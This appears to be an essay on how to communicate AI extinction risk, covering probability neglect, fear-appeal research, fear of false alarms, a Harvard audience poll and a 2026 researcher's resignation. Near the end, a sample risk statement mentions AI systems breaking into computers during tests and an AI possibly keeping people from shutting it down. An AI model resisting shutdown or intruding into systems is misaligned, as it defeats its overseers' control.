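| Losing $20 | $1 (1% chance) | $18 (99% chance) | 99 times | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 (1% chance) | $10 (99% chance) | 99 times | 1.4 times |
| Cancer, plain description | $71 (1 in 1,000,000) | $194 (1 in 100,000) | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| Cancer, gruesome description | $133 (1 in 1,000,000) | $241 (1 in 100,000) | 10 times | 1.8 times |

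In the shock study, people would pay only $3 more to avoid a near-certain shock than a very unlikely one. The arsenic result is weaker. Sunstein says that the difference between the plain and gruesome versions wasn't statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 students. The form also limited the gruesome group's answers. Ten times its average payment for the smaller risk would have been about $1,330, but the highest option was "$800 or more". Even the students who read the plain description would pay less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk, so people handle small probabilities badly whether or not they are frightened.

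The same weakness can make people complacent, because below some level they treat a risk as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was one in four million per trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Reassurance is unreliable too. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a tiny risk made people more worried about it, even when most of what they heard was reassuring.

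Extinction is so frightening that some people who hear that AI may kill everyone will probably react the same way whether the chance is 10% or 0.1%. Sunstein advises a government that wants more concern about a genuine danger to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. That may work, but the resulting concern doesn't depend on the size of the risk, and people who never heard an estimate have no reason to relax when it falls. He also suggests that a government trying to calm people about a tiny risk may do better to change the subject, which has the same drawback.

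### Fear needs something to do

Health campaigns have tested frightening messages since the 1960s. Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people what to do about the threat. Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire", according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015).

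A well-known theory predicts that frightening warnings will sometimes backfire. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that when people feel threatened and can't see anything that would help, they deal with the fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message. Albarracín's results suggest that frightening people without giving them anything to do is more often ineffective than harmful.

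Frightening messages seem to change what people think more than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared two tetanus flipcharts, one with a frightening message and one without, and found no difference.

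People who see a vaccination poster can protect themselves by visiting a clinic. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone can write to a legislator, but will never know whether it helped. A warning aimed at the public therefore needs to include a specific request, such as support for a particular bill. An engineer at an AI company has more direct options, including refusing to work on a project.

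### The price of a false alarm

Unlikely disasters usually don't happen, so people who warn about them know they will probably look wrong. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people, many of whom would withhold a warning because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a virus would kill millions within three years and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Their willingness to warn, on a 1-to-7 scale, averaged 4.56 if the public would know who they were and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another study, people chose whether to give up a quarter of a month's income to keep their names out of a storm warning. They were more willing to pay when the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people than a 99% chance of killing one million, although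 the expected deaths were about the same. The same team also surveyed 500 AI researchers, who worried more about criticism for raising an unlikely but severe AI risk than for raising a likely, moderate one.

The fear of being criticized for a false alarm is reasonable. People judged a decision to warn as less justified if the disaster didn't happen, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers. But these situations were all imagined, and the differences were modest.

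Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. But in the virus study, they told all participants that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, and an anonymous expert can't count on that. Their other suggestion, to say that a danger is unlikely but worth addressing when that is the case, is easier to adopt. After nothing happened, people found warners who had said this more trustworthy and less to blame.

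The essay *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* proposes scoring the track records of people who give warnings instead of denouncing them for every danger that doesn't arrive. One reply describes a problem that scoring doesn't solve. Suppose a wolf would harm a shepherd 100 times as much as giving a warning does, but would harm his neighbours only ten times as much as coming to help does. By the cost-loss rule, he should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but they should come only when it is above 10%. If he shouts at 2%, they will learn to stay at home even when he is sure there is a wolf.

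People warning about AI risk could state the probability of harm and let others decide whether it is high enough to act on. They would then lose no credibility when others chose not to act. Weather forecasters have some evidence that this works, since people are more likely to trust and follow a storm warning that gives a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). However, forecasters can practise on hundreds of forecasts, which is impossible when the risk is extinction.

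### One evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He talked for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of audience polls taken before and after the event, for the 89 people, out of about 180, whose answers to the two polls could be matched.

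The mean estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Those who had heard little about the subject changed theirs most.

| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
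| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so the fall in that row means very little. The newcomers' result is more interesting because their confidence also rose, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. An hour of argument can justify changing an estimate, but it gives a newcomer to such a disputed subject little reason to feel much surer of it unless they then hear from somebody who disagrees.

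The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people reporting the results. Nobody measured whether anyone was frightened or did anything differently the next week. The survey is decent evidence that a calm discussion can change the views of people who came to listen, but it doesn't show how the millions who meet the subject in a headline would react.

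### The September 2026 resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

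Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what they believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* reports that both men said today's models couldn't cause extinction. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same week.

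Some people thought Coxon had done his duty by speaking up. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, thought the important part was a senior colleague's endorsement of the warning. Speaking up was a duty only if Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, those beliefs had some basis, and the warning had a chance of changing something. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that the description was accurate, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are right, since colleagues at one company hear the same arguments.

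Coxon didn't expose any hidden wrongdoing either. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that he told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what the race would lead to. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down in public the fears they express in private, which outsiders couldn't have known. If that is true, AI companies are doing something similar to what the utility did at Three Mile Island, and this is the best argument for his speaking out.

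Others suspected marketing. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*, which cites the BBC, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the statements might reflect public relations pressures as AI companies prepared to sell shares. This explanation works only if talk of extinction attracts investors and the speakers were serving that purpose. It fits Coxon poorly, because he left before any of his shares vested. Hubinger still worked there, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product is unlikely to attract them.

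Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher Just Got a Lot More Complicated* (2026) suspected a campaign for regulation instead. It pointed out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive interview with the Wall Street Journal, that three AI safety advocates had reposted him within 15 minutes, and that a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz had given him a $20,000 scholarship in 2022. It also relayed a claim that he had worked at Anthropic for less than two months, although he says four. Townhall accepts that none of this disproves what he said, and Coxon denied working with anyone else on the announcement. Careful planning alone doesn't distinguish a campaign from a sincere warning, because somebody who believed that everyone might die would also plan the announcement carefully. Evidence that advocates had paid for his claims or written them would distinguish the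 two.

Whether Coxon panicked depends on whether his response was tied to an estimate, counted its costs and had a stopping point. He gave no probability in the thread, which is a fault because "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 60% one. He did better on costs, calling a temporary ban on improving models "costly". He was vague about what would end the ban, though he wanted a rigorous understanding of a system's mind before anyone trained it towards superintelligence.

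169 million views don't show that anyone in the public panicked. The writer Claire Berlinski, in a note attached to a repost of Josh of Arc's *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (2026), wished the essay were right about "the herd moving". She saw only "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress. Whatever prompted the White House accord that followed three weeks later, it was voluntary, and a panicked government would likely have asked for more.

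### How to state a risk

Some of the confusion in September came from wording. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger's "within the next decade" sound alike, but the first meant about four years and the second meant ten. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the time span.

A warning needs the same parts as a usable estimate (the event, a probability with a range, the time span, the reasons and what would change the number), plus the action the speaker wants. Coxon's claim that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" might then become the following, with invented numbers:

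"I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030, though I could defend anything from 2% to 30%. Today's models can't do it. The danger comes from systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and companies are racing to build these without a reliable way to control them. I would lower my estimate if outside experts tested a way to control them and couldn't defeat it. Until then, I want the companies to stop improving their most capable models for a year, even though that would delay some medical research."

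People who dismiss the danger should have to meet the same standard. Somebody who says "Killer AI is science fiction, so don't panic" and holds roughly the superforecasters' view could say this instead:

"I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and I wouldn't go above 1%. People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. AI systems have broken into other people's computers, but only during tests, and I would raise my estimate if one kept people from shutting it down. I would pay for outside evaluators at the AI companies now, but I oppose a year's delay, because it would probably cause more deaths than it prevented."

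The second speaker is still reassuring, but a listener can now disagree with a particular number or reason. Most people will read only the headline, and neither statement fits in one, but a headline can still give the event, the probability and the date. "Anthropic researcher puts chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10%" does this in the same number of words as the CBS headline.
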